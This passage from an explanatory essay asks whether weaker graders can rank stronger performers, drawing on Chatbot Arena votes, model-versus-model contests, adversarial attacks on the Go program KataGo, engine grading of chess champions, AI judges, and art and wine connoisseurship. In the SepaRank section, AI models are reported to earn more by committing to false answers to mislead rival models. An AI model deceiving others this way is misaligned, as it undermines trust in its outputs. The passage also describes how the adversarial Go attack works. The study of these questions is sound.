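Voters also like answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports on 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim. The more validating answer had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. Some of that is deserved, since users are often right. But when the user made a mistaken claim about morals or personal relationships, the advantage grew to 23.4 points. Voters who are wrong about such questions are poor judges of answers that correct them. In another collection of human votes, Community Alignment, however, validating answers to the same kind of claim did slightly worse than their rivals, so the bias is not inevitable.

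People's standards change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) covers 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the whole rise.

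Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues also estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, a gain of about 220 Elo points. Yet across the site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). Anyone who tracked only the rejections would have concluded that the models had not improved. Votes are therefore much better for ranking models than for deciding whether an answer is acceptable, although a steady ranking could still reflect a consistent preference for bold text.

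Even so, arena rankings contain information about skill. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between human ratings and progress on benchmarks across ten models, though the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes between answers of different lengths. WildBench, in which an AI judge rates chat answers, had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.95. An AI judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the voters, so the lower correlations with benchmarks of science questions (0.77) and scientific programming (0.82) are better evidence that the votes reflect ability.

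### Contests without human voters

If human votes are the weak point, models could set one another problems, as chess players do. The obvious design has one model ask and another answer, but the asker can then win without being more intelligent. It can ask "What number am I thinking of?" or ask its opponent to factorise a huge number that it made by multiplying two secret primes.

Han and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that incentive in a contest called SepaRank.

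1. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers and commits in secret to one of them.
2. Several other models, the solvers, each state a probability for that answer.
3. Each solver earns more the closer its probability comes to the committed answer, under a rule that makes honest probabilities the best policy.
4. The proposer earns more the further apart the solvers' probabilities are, as measured by their variance.

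If three solvers answer 0.9 and two answer 0.1, the variance is about 0.15. A proposer scores almost nothing for an easy question, because all the solvers are confident of the same answer. A question about a secret coin toss should also score nothing, because sensible solvers will all answer 0.5. To score well, a proposer has to find questions that some models can answer and others cannot.

Eleven models from five companies played ten games of 20 rounds. In each round, every model took a turn as proposer, with five of the others as solvers. In one version, the proposers wrote short computer programs and committed to the output; in the other, they wrote questions in ordinary language. The two versions gave very similar rankings, with GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.4 at the top and the much older GPT 4o-mini at the bottom. GPT 4o-mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time and stayed confident, so it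 would have scored better by always answering 0.5.

The models' SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with their average scores on existing benchmarks. This is impressive for a contest with no outside answer key, but the runs were few and the confidence intervals wide. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among close rivals. Han and colleagues ran them with as little reasoning as possible to save money, and suspect that this is why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did so badly. The benchmarks also have answer keys that people could write, so agreement with them cannot show that the contest would still rank models correctly once nobody could write the key.

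The contest also rewarded deception. In the version with programs, where anyone could run the code and see the true output, proposers committed to the right answer 87% of the time, but they earned 2.4 times as much when they committed to a false one. A false commitment may have split the solvers into those who worked out the answer and those who expected a trick. GPT 5.5, which had the best score, was the least honest proposer. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and placed lower than expected from its benchmark results. A high SepaRank score therefore reflects skill at predicting and misleading other models as well as at solving problems.

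*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics contest between models that makes false answers harder to use. The model that sets a question must also answer it, and if its opponent can show that this answer is wrong, the question is void. Otherwise, the opponent gives its own answer, which the questioner must accept or challenge by pointing to a specific error. A panel of other models rules on the challenge, and people step in if the panel is not unanimous.

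The results go into a Bradley–Terry model that treats each question as an opponent, so questions have ratings too. The order of the eight models tested stayed the same when weaker models took over the human role. But an answer counts as correct if nobody proves it wrong, so an error that all the models share will go undetected and the ranking will not reflect it.

### A champion with a gross weakness

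Go has as clear a winner as chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, try to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is far better than any human in ordinary play, and professionals use it to analyse their games. Shin Jin-seo, one of the best players in the world, needed a two-stone head start to beat it 2–1.

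In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. An early version won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, which a simple patch prevented. The next version won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

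The winning program is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting it surround a small group of stones and then surrounding KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but fails to detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate falls only just before it loses the stones, often one move before. KataGo gets little practice with such rings because they rarely come up when it trains against itself.

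People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the method as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

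No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats. The attacking program would be rated more than 600 points above the best Go program available if it played only KataGo, but below amateurs if it played only them.

KataGo's high rating is still a good guide to how it will do against ordinary opponents. The rating is a kind of average over the opponents it has met, and for three years none of them found the trick, although many enthusiasts and professionals played the program. Someone deciding whether to trust a system against people looking for its weaknesses needs a different test, in which a determined attacker does the same.

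KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The new versions learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table gives results for defended programs searching very deeply, at 65,536 steps per move.

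| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot legally recapture. An attacker using this trick won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that was searching less deeply.

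The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

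## The view that weaker graders can rank stronger players: computer analysis of chess games

Chess results cannot show whether José Raúl Capablanca, world champion from 1921 to 1927, was a better player than Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title in 2000. They never played each other, and the pool of players changed completely between their careers, so comparing them through a chain of opponents is unreliable. But their games were recorded, and several researchers have used computers to rank champions by the quality of their moves, not game results. In the best-known early study, the computer was a weaker player than most of the champions it graded.

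### Fourteen champions and one modest program

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, the computer scientists Guid and Bratko compared the fourteen champions from Wilhelm Steinitz, who won the first official title match in 1886, through Kramnik. They used Crafty, an open-source chess engine, as the grader. Crafty was rated about 2620, while champions since the 1970s have been rated around 2800.

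A chess engine values positions in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. For each move, Guid and Bratko took Crafty's value for the move it thought best and its value for the move the champion played, and averaged the differences:

mean loss = sum of |value of best move − value of move played| / number of moves.

If the best move is worth +0.40 and the champion's move +0.25, the champion loses 0.15 on that move. A lower average is better.

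Crafty searched 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and further where captures were still in progress. Guid and Bratko skipped the first eleven moves of each game because later champions could learn openings that earlier ones had to invent. They also left out moves in positions that were clearly won or lost, since a player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one. The sample contained more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 title match games.

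| Champion | Average loss per move | Expected loss in equally complex positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capablanca | 0.1008 | 0.1110 |
| Kramnik | 0.1058 | 0.1053 |
| Karpov | 0.1275 | 0.1286 |
| Kasparov | 0.1292 | 0.1303 |
| Fischer | 0.1383 | 0.1365 |
| Euwe | 0.1777 | 0.1745 |
| Steinitz | 0.2300 | 0.2219 |

The right-hand column adjusts for some players having had easier decisions. Guid and Bratko called a position complex if Crafty's choice of best move kept changing as it searched deeper. Each time the best move changed, they added the difference in value between the new best move and the second best. A position where the best move changes twice, with leads of 0.3 and 0.1 over the second best, has a complexity of 0.4. By this measure, Capablanca's positions were the simplest of any champion's, and Steinitz's and Mikhail Tal's were the most complex. When Guid and Bratko estimated how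 all the players would do in positions of the same average complexity, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca, so Capablanca's first place was partly due to his liking for simple positions.

### Changing the grader

Many readers objected that a program rated 2620 could not judge players rated 2800. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested this objection by making the grader even weaker, comparing Crafty's grades at every search depth from 2 plies to 12. Crafty plays much worse when it looks only 2 plies ahead, yet Capablanca still came first, and Euwe and Steinitz still came last. In 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

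In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko then tried three stronger engines: Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They graded the play of Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, and used more than 20,000 positions from the other champions as a comparison group. All three engines, at every search depth, ranked Capablanca first, the comparison group second, Euwe third and Steinitz last.

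The engines agreed on this order even though they often disagreed about positions. Ten programs, including different versions of the same engine, each searched 12 plies into one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, and their values ranged from −0.35 to +0.20. The average losses also varied by engine. Kasparov's 0.1292 is therefore not an absolute measure of his play or a prediction of how he would have fared against Crafty.

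Players with similar scores could change places depending on the engine. Crafty ranked Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead. Bobby Fischer did much better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style may affect the ranking to a limited extent, but that engines agree when one player is clearly stronger.

In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan later used Stockfish, a far stronger engine than Crafty. Their data supported Crafty's ability to rank the champions, but not to rate them. They also noticed that the engine had to search deeper before better players' scores settled.

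Later work gives less support to Capablanca's first place. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes a study in which the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot ran Stockfish on 26,000 games played by champions and predicted how the champions would have done against one another in their best years. Magnus Carlsen came first, Kramnik second and Fischer third, and Capablanca was not among the ten players in the table. Alliot used far more games and a different formula, so his list doesn't show that Crafty graded badly, but who tops such a list clearly depends on choices unrelated to the engine's strength.

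### The tone-deaf judge

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Søren Riis (2006), a computer scientist who once played at a rating of 2300, argued that the study had found the champion who played most like Crafty. He compared Crafty to a tone-deaf judge of composers and pointed out that it would necessarily give itself a perfect score. It would also tend to rank the best engines in reverse order, because an engine much stronger than Crafty would choose different moves more often.

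One of his examples was a 2001 game in which Kasparov beat Nigel Short with a bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 plies, marked the move down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best.

Guid and Bratko had some evidence against the claim about engines. They had used Crafty to grade five strong programs in matches against top humans, and all five lost less per move (0.062 to 0.090) than any champion. Deep Blue lost 0.076 against Kasparov. So Crafty did not penalise these programs for being stronger than it was. But each program played only four to eight games, too few to show whether Crafty could rank them. Haworth and colleagues also warn that chess engines tend to make the same mistakes, so the programs may have graded well because Crafty shared their errors.

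Guid and Bratko's reply, which appeared alongside Riis's article, used much the same arithmetic as the earlier example of a judge marking tests. Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the grading program finds it in 70%. Each position has ten inferior moves, and a player or program that misses the best move picks one of them at random. The program will then agree with the three players in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of positions. These scores are all too low and the gaps between them have shrunk by a third, but the order is right, and the program does not favour the third player, who is as weak as it is. With enough positions, any program that does better than guessing will get the order right. Guessing among the eleven moves would find the best one in 9% of positions, so even a program that found it in 10% would be good enough.

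This depends on the assumption, which Guid and Bratko stated openly, that the program's mistakes are independent of the players'. Under that assumption, the program and the 70% player both go wrong in 9% of positions, and they rarely choose the same wrong move. Suppose instead that they both go wrong in 15% of positions and choose the same wrong move in half of those. They then agree in 55% + 7.5% = 62.5% of positions, which puts the 70% player, the worst of the group, ahead of the 80% player. Grading more games would not remove these correlated errors.

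In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta agreed with some of the criticism. Average loss measures how far a player differs from the engine, and the engine may be wrong. The measure also favours quiet players over those who steer the game into difficult positions where they expect to outplay their opponents. Regan and colleagues raised the possibility that Rybka 3's developers had tuned it on Fischer's games, which might help explain why Fischer did better under that engine. They accepted only the extremes of Guid and Bratko's ranking, with Capablanca making the smallest average error and Steinitz the largest.

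One of Riis's objections applies even to a perfect grader. In a theoretically drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, but the best one against a human is the one most likely to lead that opponent into a mistake. An engine's valuation does not measure this. Tal won a world title partly by playing moves that made his opponents likely to err.

### Taking account of the alternatives

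A player shows very little skill by finding the only sensible move. In 2009 the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov lost a game quickly and accused his opponent of getting help from the chess engine Rybka, because so many of the opponent's moves matched its choices. Regan and colleagues judged the moves relatively obvious and thought a strong player could easily have found them unaided.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used Rybka 3 to evaluate nearly every legal move in a position, up to a limit of 50. Their model then predicts how often a player of a given strength will choose each move.

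1. For each move i, δ_i is the amount by which it is worse than the best move. The model shrinks this amount when one side is well ahead, because people then care less about small differences.
2. A curve turns δ_i into a number between 0 and 1: y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c).
3. The chance of choosing move i is p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where p_0 is the chance of choosing the best move. The chances must add up to 1, which determines p_0.

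The parameters s and c describe the player's skill. A player with a small s can detect small differences between moves, and one with a large c rarely makes bad mistakes.

If a player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 has only two moves, and the second is worse by δ = 0.1, then δ/s = 1 and y = e^(−1), or about 0.37. The chance of the second move is therefore p_0^2.72, where p_0 is the chance of the better move. The two chances add up to 1 when p_0 is about 0.67, so the player has about a 0.33 chance of choosing the inferior move.

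Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to thousands of moves by players of known rating. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) gives s = 0.078 and c = 0.502 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.165 and c = 0.431 for players rated 1600. Under the model, the 2700 player would choose the better move in the two-move position 69% of the time, and the 1600 player 64%. A single decision like this one hardly distinguishes the two players, even though the 2700 player would easily beat the 1600 player over a whole game.

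Once fitted, the model also works in reverse, estimating an Elo rating from a set of moves. It can therefore measure the gap between players who never met, which average loss could not do. With many moves, the estimates agree well with ratings based on game results. Regan estimated a rating of 2742 from about 52,000 moves in the strongest tournaments, whose players had an average rating of 2760. For single tournaments, the estimate could be more than 100 points too high or too low. The grader, Rybka 3, was again no stronger than the best players, since Regan and Haworth estimated its rating at between 2650 and 2700 at the search depth they used.

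Even this model seems to overrate players in quiet games. Regan estimates that in the 1984 title match, Karpov and Kasparov together played at 2588 in the first nine games and at 3002 in games 10 to 29, all but one of which ended in a draw. The higher figure probably reflects fewer chances to go wrong rather than a 400-point improvement in a few weeks.

### How averaging helps a weak grader

A weak grader can rank strong players because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose player A really loses 0.05 pawns less per move than player B, and that the grader's error on each move has a standard deviation of 0.5 pawns, ten times the gap. If the grader marks n moves by each player, the standard error of the measured gap is

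0.5 × √(2/n).

With 30 moves per player, about one game, the standard error is 0.13, which is large enough to hide the gap. With 1,500 moves per player, it falls to 0.018, and the gap is easy to see. Regan gives 50 games, or about 1,500 important decisions, as a busy year for a professional. The small sample of 50 results is a good reason to grade the moves instead.

Suppose the grader also dislikes A's attacking style and takes off an extra 0.06 pawns per move. The measured gap will settle at −0.01, in B's favour. The table shows the chance that the grader ranks A first, assuming normally distributed errors.

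| Moves graded per player | Standard error | Chance of the right order without bias | Chance of the right order with bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.13 | 65% | 47% |
| 1,500 | 0.018 | 99.7% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

More data averages out a grader's random errors but doesn't remove its bias. If the bias favors the weaker player by more than the true gap between the players, more data makes the grader more reliably wrong. A smaller bias shrinks the measured gap without reversing the order. The champions' rankings fit this pattern. Capablanca and Steinitz were 0.129 pawns apart, and no engine's bias was large enough to reverse their order. Karpov and Kasparov were 0.0017 pawns apart, and at the noise level in this example, it would take about 170,000 moves by each just to bring the standard error down to the size of the gap.

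Averaging doesn't make a verdict on a single move more accurate. If two moves differ by 0.05 pawns, this grader will rate the better one higher only about 52% or 53% of the time. Crafty's two-pawn error on Kasparov's bishop move, spread over 1,500 moves, changes his average by little more than 0.001 pawns, so it barely affects his place in the ranking. But a player who relied on Crafty's evaluation during the game would have rejected the move and missed the win.

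### Do AI judges meet the condition?

Developers now often use one AI model to grade the work of others, hoping for the same benefit from averaging. An AI judge can make many mistakes and still rank models correctly, as long as its mistakes don't favour some models over others. Small biases matter most when the judge compares the best models.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 12% of model A's correct answers, perhaps because A writes them in an unusual form, and 8% of model B's, and that it never accepts a wrong answer. If A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, they score 53% and 37%, and the order is correct. If A is right 99% of the time and B 96%, they score 87.1% and 88.3%, and B wrongly comes first because the difference in accuracy is too small to outweigh the judge's higher rejection rate for A.

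In mathematics, judges make such mistakes even when each problem has a single exact answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, cleaned up a set of 4,181 hard problems and compared two AI judges on it, GPT-5 mini and the older Omni-Judge. Human experts examined cases where the two disagreed and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of them. Omni-Judge's overall error rate was lower, because that figure covers only disagreements, and it also leaves out any mistakes that both judges made. Ballon and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more competent judges, because a judge's errors can hide real differences between models. They found that this happened well before the models came close to full marks.

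Teaching is harder to mark than mathematics. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 77 teams built AI systems that make lesson videos for a particular pupil. An AI judge scored 1,612 videos from 1 to 5 on accuracy, logic, presentation and fit to the pupil. It identified many weak or off-topic entries, and 59 people then voted blind on the ten highest-scoring systems.

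Among those ten, the rank correlation between the judge's order and the voters' was −0.17, so the two hardly agreed. The judge's top two systems came eighth and tenth in the vote. The voters' favourite, which the judge had ranked fourth, also won the final in front of a panel of teachers, school principals and professors. The ten systems' average scores were all between 4.47 and 4.66, so the judge was ranking them on tiny differences. The judge's scores changed little when it was run again, so it was reliable, but it was not a valid guide to which of the best systems taught better.

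The low correlation is partly a result of the contest's design, because ten systems are a small sample and the judge had chosen them itself, which guaranteed that their scores would be close. Another result is harder to explain this way. For comparison, the organisers also tested a simple program of their own, outside the contest, that searched a library of existing videos and returned the closest match. The judge gave it very low marks for accuracy and logic, mainly because the videos did not cover everything in the request. Yet people preferred its videos to the second-placed system's in six of nine comparisons, and to the fifth-placed system's in eight of nine. The judge could separate weak AI systems from strong ones, but it badly underrated a different kind of work.

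In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger bias of this kind. They asked 105 researchers to compare anonymous scientific literature reviews, written by people or AI systems, on topics the researchers knew. The AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. On an Elo-style scale, the human drafts scored 1669 based on the researchers' votes, and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, scored 1449. When an AI model, Qwen3 235B, was the judge, GPT-5.2 scored 2490 and the human drafts 310.

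With the human drafts left out, the judge ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. Nearly all of its error came from a bias against human writing. In both swaps, the system that moved up was a Qwen model, as is the judge. Two small changes are weak evidence, but they are what Riis's argument about Crafty would predict.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhao and colleagues compared how two AI judges, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, decided which draft was more useful overall. The two agreed with each other 75% of the time, but Qwen3 agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time. Zhao and colleagues think both AI judges favor fluent, well-formatted text. If so, their agreement is little better as evidence than agreement among the guru's followers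 in Goldman's example, and a panel of such judges could unanimously choose the wrong draft.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the bias by showing the judge examples of experts' decisions and of research gaps that human authors had identified. The judge's rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The correction worked because the experts could tell which reviews were better, but nobody could supply such examples for work beyond every expert's ability.

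## The view that a trained eye or palate can tell: art attribution and wine tasting

An art dealer may recognise a painter's hand within seconds, much as most people recognise a friend's voice on the phone, and be unable to list the features they recognised. Connoisseurs of art and wine hold that this ability comes from long exposure to many works, and that written rules cannot fully replace it. A connoisseur gives one verdict on the whole work, whereas a chess engine grades individual moves. If connoisseurs are right, people can judge work they could never produce. For example, a critic who has looked at paintings for thirty years could judge them without being able to paint.

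### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key confirms that the men tasted iron and leather, but it is no evidence of whether the wine was good, as they also claimed. Each man also missed the flavour that the other noticed. Hume adds that they would have been just as good at tasting if nobody had emptied the cask, though they would have found it harder to convince the people laughing at them.

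In Hume's account, practice changes what a person perceives. A beginner can at most say that a work as a whole is beautiful or ugly, while an experienced critic notices each merit and fault separately. Comparison also matters, since someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire their bright colours. Hume's true judge combines practice and comparison with good sense, delicate perception and freedom from prejudice, and the joint verdict of such judges is his standard of taste.

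Hume asks, "But where are such critics to be found?", which is the novice/expert problem again. He answers that whether someone is prejudiced or has a fine perception is a question of fact, and people can argue about it as they do about other facts. For a critic who can't see a fault, he proposes a substitute for the key. Someone shows the critic a general principle of art, illustrates it with works whose effect the critic already feels, and then applies it to the disputed work. This is close to Nguyen's example of the friend who points out details in a painting. Hume also relies on time to separate Homer, who has pleased readers for two thousand years, from bad poets who may be fashionable for a while, but this is little help in judging a new poem.

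Hume allows that good critics can differ without either being wrong. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. So disagreement between two wine judges need not count against either of them. A judge who gives the same wine different marks on the same day is harder to excuse, although Hume warns that a first, hurried encounter with a work confuses the judgment.

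### Ears and hands

Giovanni Morelli, an Italian politician who had trained in medicine, thought art historians were looking at the wrong parts of paintings. A copyist takes the most trouble over the composition, pose and expression. But painters draw ear lobes and fingernails largely from habit, so a copyist is likely to give them his own usual shape. In the 1870s Morelli began publishing attributions based on such details, comparing the ears and hands in doubtful pictures with those in pictures whose painter was known.

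Morelli's most famous success was attributing a *Sleeping Venus* in Dresden to Giorgione, who died in 1510. The museum had catalogued it as a 17th-century copy of a lost Titian. A Venetian nobleman's notes from 1525 describe a sleeping Venus by Giorgione with a Cupid that Titian had finished, and X-rays later revealed a Cupid under the paint at her feet. Scholars still argue about how much of the picture Titian painted, but the notes and the X-rays are both evidence against the museum's old label.

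Morelli turned part of the connoisseur's skill into a method a careful beginner could apply. It needs some securely attributed pictures, and it works best on copyists who don't know about it. Once Morelli had published it, forgers could study ears too. It also works less well on a master's own pupils, who may have learned to draw ears from him.

### False Vermeers and doubtful Rembrandts

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, examined a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* and declared it the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer. A Rotterdam museum bought it for more than half a million guilders. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch contemporary of Bredius, had forged it. He used a genuine 17th-century canvas and mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin, then baked the paint until it was hard enough to pass for old.

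Van Meegeren had also chosen a subject that art historians hoped to find. They knew of an early biblical scene by Vermeer and suspected that he had painted others. Because they shared this expectation, their agreement was much weaker evidence than the agreement of independent witnesses. An agent of the dealer Joseph Duveen, however, saw the picture in 1937 and reported that it was a "rotten fake". A museum director with no expertise of his own would have had to choose between Bredius and the agent, and Bredius had the better credentials.

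Van Meegeren then sold five more biblical "Vermeers", which look clumsier to modern eyes. Experts had accepted the forged *Emmaus* as genuine, so they could judge the later paintings by their resemblance to it.

Connoisseurs did not uncover the fraud. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. He produced another "Vermeer" in front of witnesses, and chemists found the resin in his pictures. In the 1960s the American chemist Bernard Keisch added a test based on lead white, a common pigment. Refining lead removes most of the radium that replenishes a radioactive form of the metal, lead-210, so the surplus lead-210 halves about every 22 years. The share left after t years is

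2^(−t/22).

About one part in 13,000 of the original lead-210 is left after 300 years, but 39% remains after 30. In the *Emmaus*, Keisch found lead-210 about ten times as active as the radium. In Vermeer's *Lacemaker* the two were nearly equal, as they should be in old paint.

Laboratory tests are much better at overturning an attribution than at confirming one. Modern resin in the paint rules out Vermeer, but 17th-century paint could also have been used by his contemporaries. The Rembrandt Research Project, a team of Dutch art historians founded in 1968, constantly ran into this problem. Bredius had listed more than 600 paintings as Rembrandt's in 1935, and the team expected technical tests to expose many as later imitations. Instead, tree rings in the oak panels and other evidence dated most of the doubtful pictures to the 17th century. Many probably came from Rembrandt's own workshop,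 where pupils imitated his style using the same materials. The team therefore still relied heavily on visual judgment to tell his work from theirs.

Experts' visual judgments changed over time. The project's early volumes sorted pictures into accepted, undecided and rejected. Most of the founding members left in the 1990s, and the project changed its approach under Ernst van de Wetering. By the final volume, in 2014, he had accepted dozens of pictures that earlier scholars had doubted or rejected, though his list was about half as long as Bredius's. One disputed picture, *Saul and David*, had belonged to Bredius. The art historian Horst Gerson rejected it in 1969, and the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague reattributed it to Rembrandt in 2015 after eight years of research. No test like Keisch's can settle whether Gerson or the museum was right.

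Provenance, the record of who has owned a picture, can confirm an attribution if it goes back to the artist, but it can be forged. In the 1980s and 1990s John Drewe planted false records in British archives to support forgeries painted by his accomplice John Myatt, so buyers who checked the documents instead of trusting their own eyes were still deceived.

### Could a child have painted it?

Telling a Rembrandt from a painting by his best pupil is about as hard as attribution gets. The psychologists Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner tested a much easier comparison in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011). They paired 30 paintings by abstract expressionists such as Mark Rothko with similar-looking paintings by children, monkeys, apes and elephants. According to Pacific Standard's *A Chimp Couldn’t Have Created That Painting*, 32 studio art students and 40 psychology students said which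 picture in each pair they liked more and which was the better work of art.

In the ten pairs without labels, the art students judged the professional's picture better 67.5% of the time and the psychology students 65.5%, too small a difference to show that training helped. The art students did like the professional work more often, 62% of the time against 56%. Studio art majors have much less experience than connoisseurs, so the result doesn't show how much decades of looking at art might help.

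The other 20 pairs had labels, half of them swapped. Winner's *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (The Wall Street Journal, 2018) reports that people without art training preferred the professional's work 79% of the time when the labels were right and 62% when a label credited it to a child or animal. False labels therefore hurt the professionals surprisingly little, though correct ones helped them a good deal.

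*Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs* (Simkin, 2011) converted the art students' choices into a chess rating. The students chose the professional's painting in 67% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of less than 200 Elo points. If a gorilla counts as a novice, the great abstract painters are weak club players at best. Simkin's joke does not account for guessing, which shrinks the measured lead, as it does when people vote on language models. If the professional's painting were always better but viewers saw this only 31% of the time and otherwise guessed, they would choose it in 65.5% of comparisons, the same share as the psychology students. The percentage therefore cannot distinguish a small gap between painters from a large gap that viewers rarely notice.

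If viewers made independent mistakes and all pairs were equally hard, a majority of 25 viewers who were each right 65.5% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. But some paintings mislead most viewers. *You Can't Ape It*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a follow-up study in which people saw the pictures one at a time and said whether an artist had made each. For Charles Seliger's *Forest Echoes*, 94% said yes. Only 12% did for Joan Mitchell's *Pastel*, so the majority of a larger crowd would have been more likely to get it wrong.

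Viewers who did not know that any of the pictures were by children or animals rated the artists' works higher for intention and visual structure. Alvarez, Winner and colleagues (2015), in *What Gaze Fixation and Pupil Dilation Can Tell Us About Perceived Differences*, tracked the eyes of 48 psychology students. The students looked longer at the artists' works when asked which was better, but not when asked which they liked. Choices were recorded for only 25 of them, who picked the artists' works more often than chance when judging quality, but at chance when saying which they liked. Untrained people can evidently see a real difference between these paintings, but they still choose wrongly about a third of the time when comparing famous artists with toddlers.

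### The Paris tasting

Wine suits blind tests better than painting, because an organiser can hide the label and pour everyone the same wine. On 24 May 1976 the British wine merchant Steven Spurrier and his colleague Patricia Gallagher gave nine French experts ten red wines, four from Bordeaux and six from California, to score out of 20. A Californian wine, the 1973 Stag's Leap, had the highest total, ahead of Château Mouton-Rothschild. According to Marginal Revolution's *Karl Storchmann reports from the front* (2012), one judge, the editor of a French wine magazine, demanded her score card back when she learned which wines she had praised.

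The Judgment of Paris showed that its expert judges could not reliably put Bordeaux first without seeing the label. It is much weaker evidence that Stag's Leap was the best wine. *Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero, 2022) shows that Stag's Leap would have tied with Mouton-Rothschild if one judge had given it 15 points instead of 16.5. Averaged over the nine judges, the winning margin was 0.17 points.

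In *Analysis of a Wine Tasting* (2006), the statistician Dennis Lindley found that even skilled tasters are often off by as much as 3 points. If a taster's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two nine-judge averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/9), or 0.94 points. Two equally good wines would then finish at least 0.17 points apart about 86% of the time. Lindley did find real differences among the wines, and between the French and American reds, but the scores were too noisy to choose between the top two.

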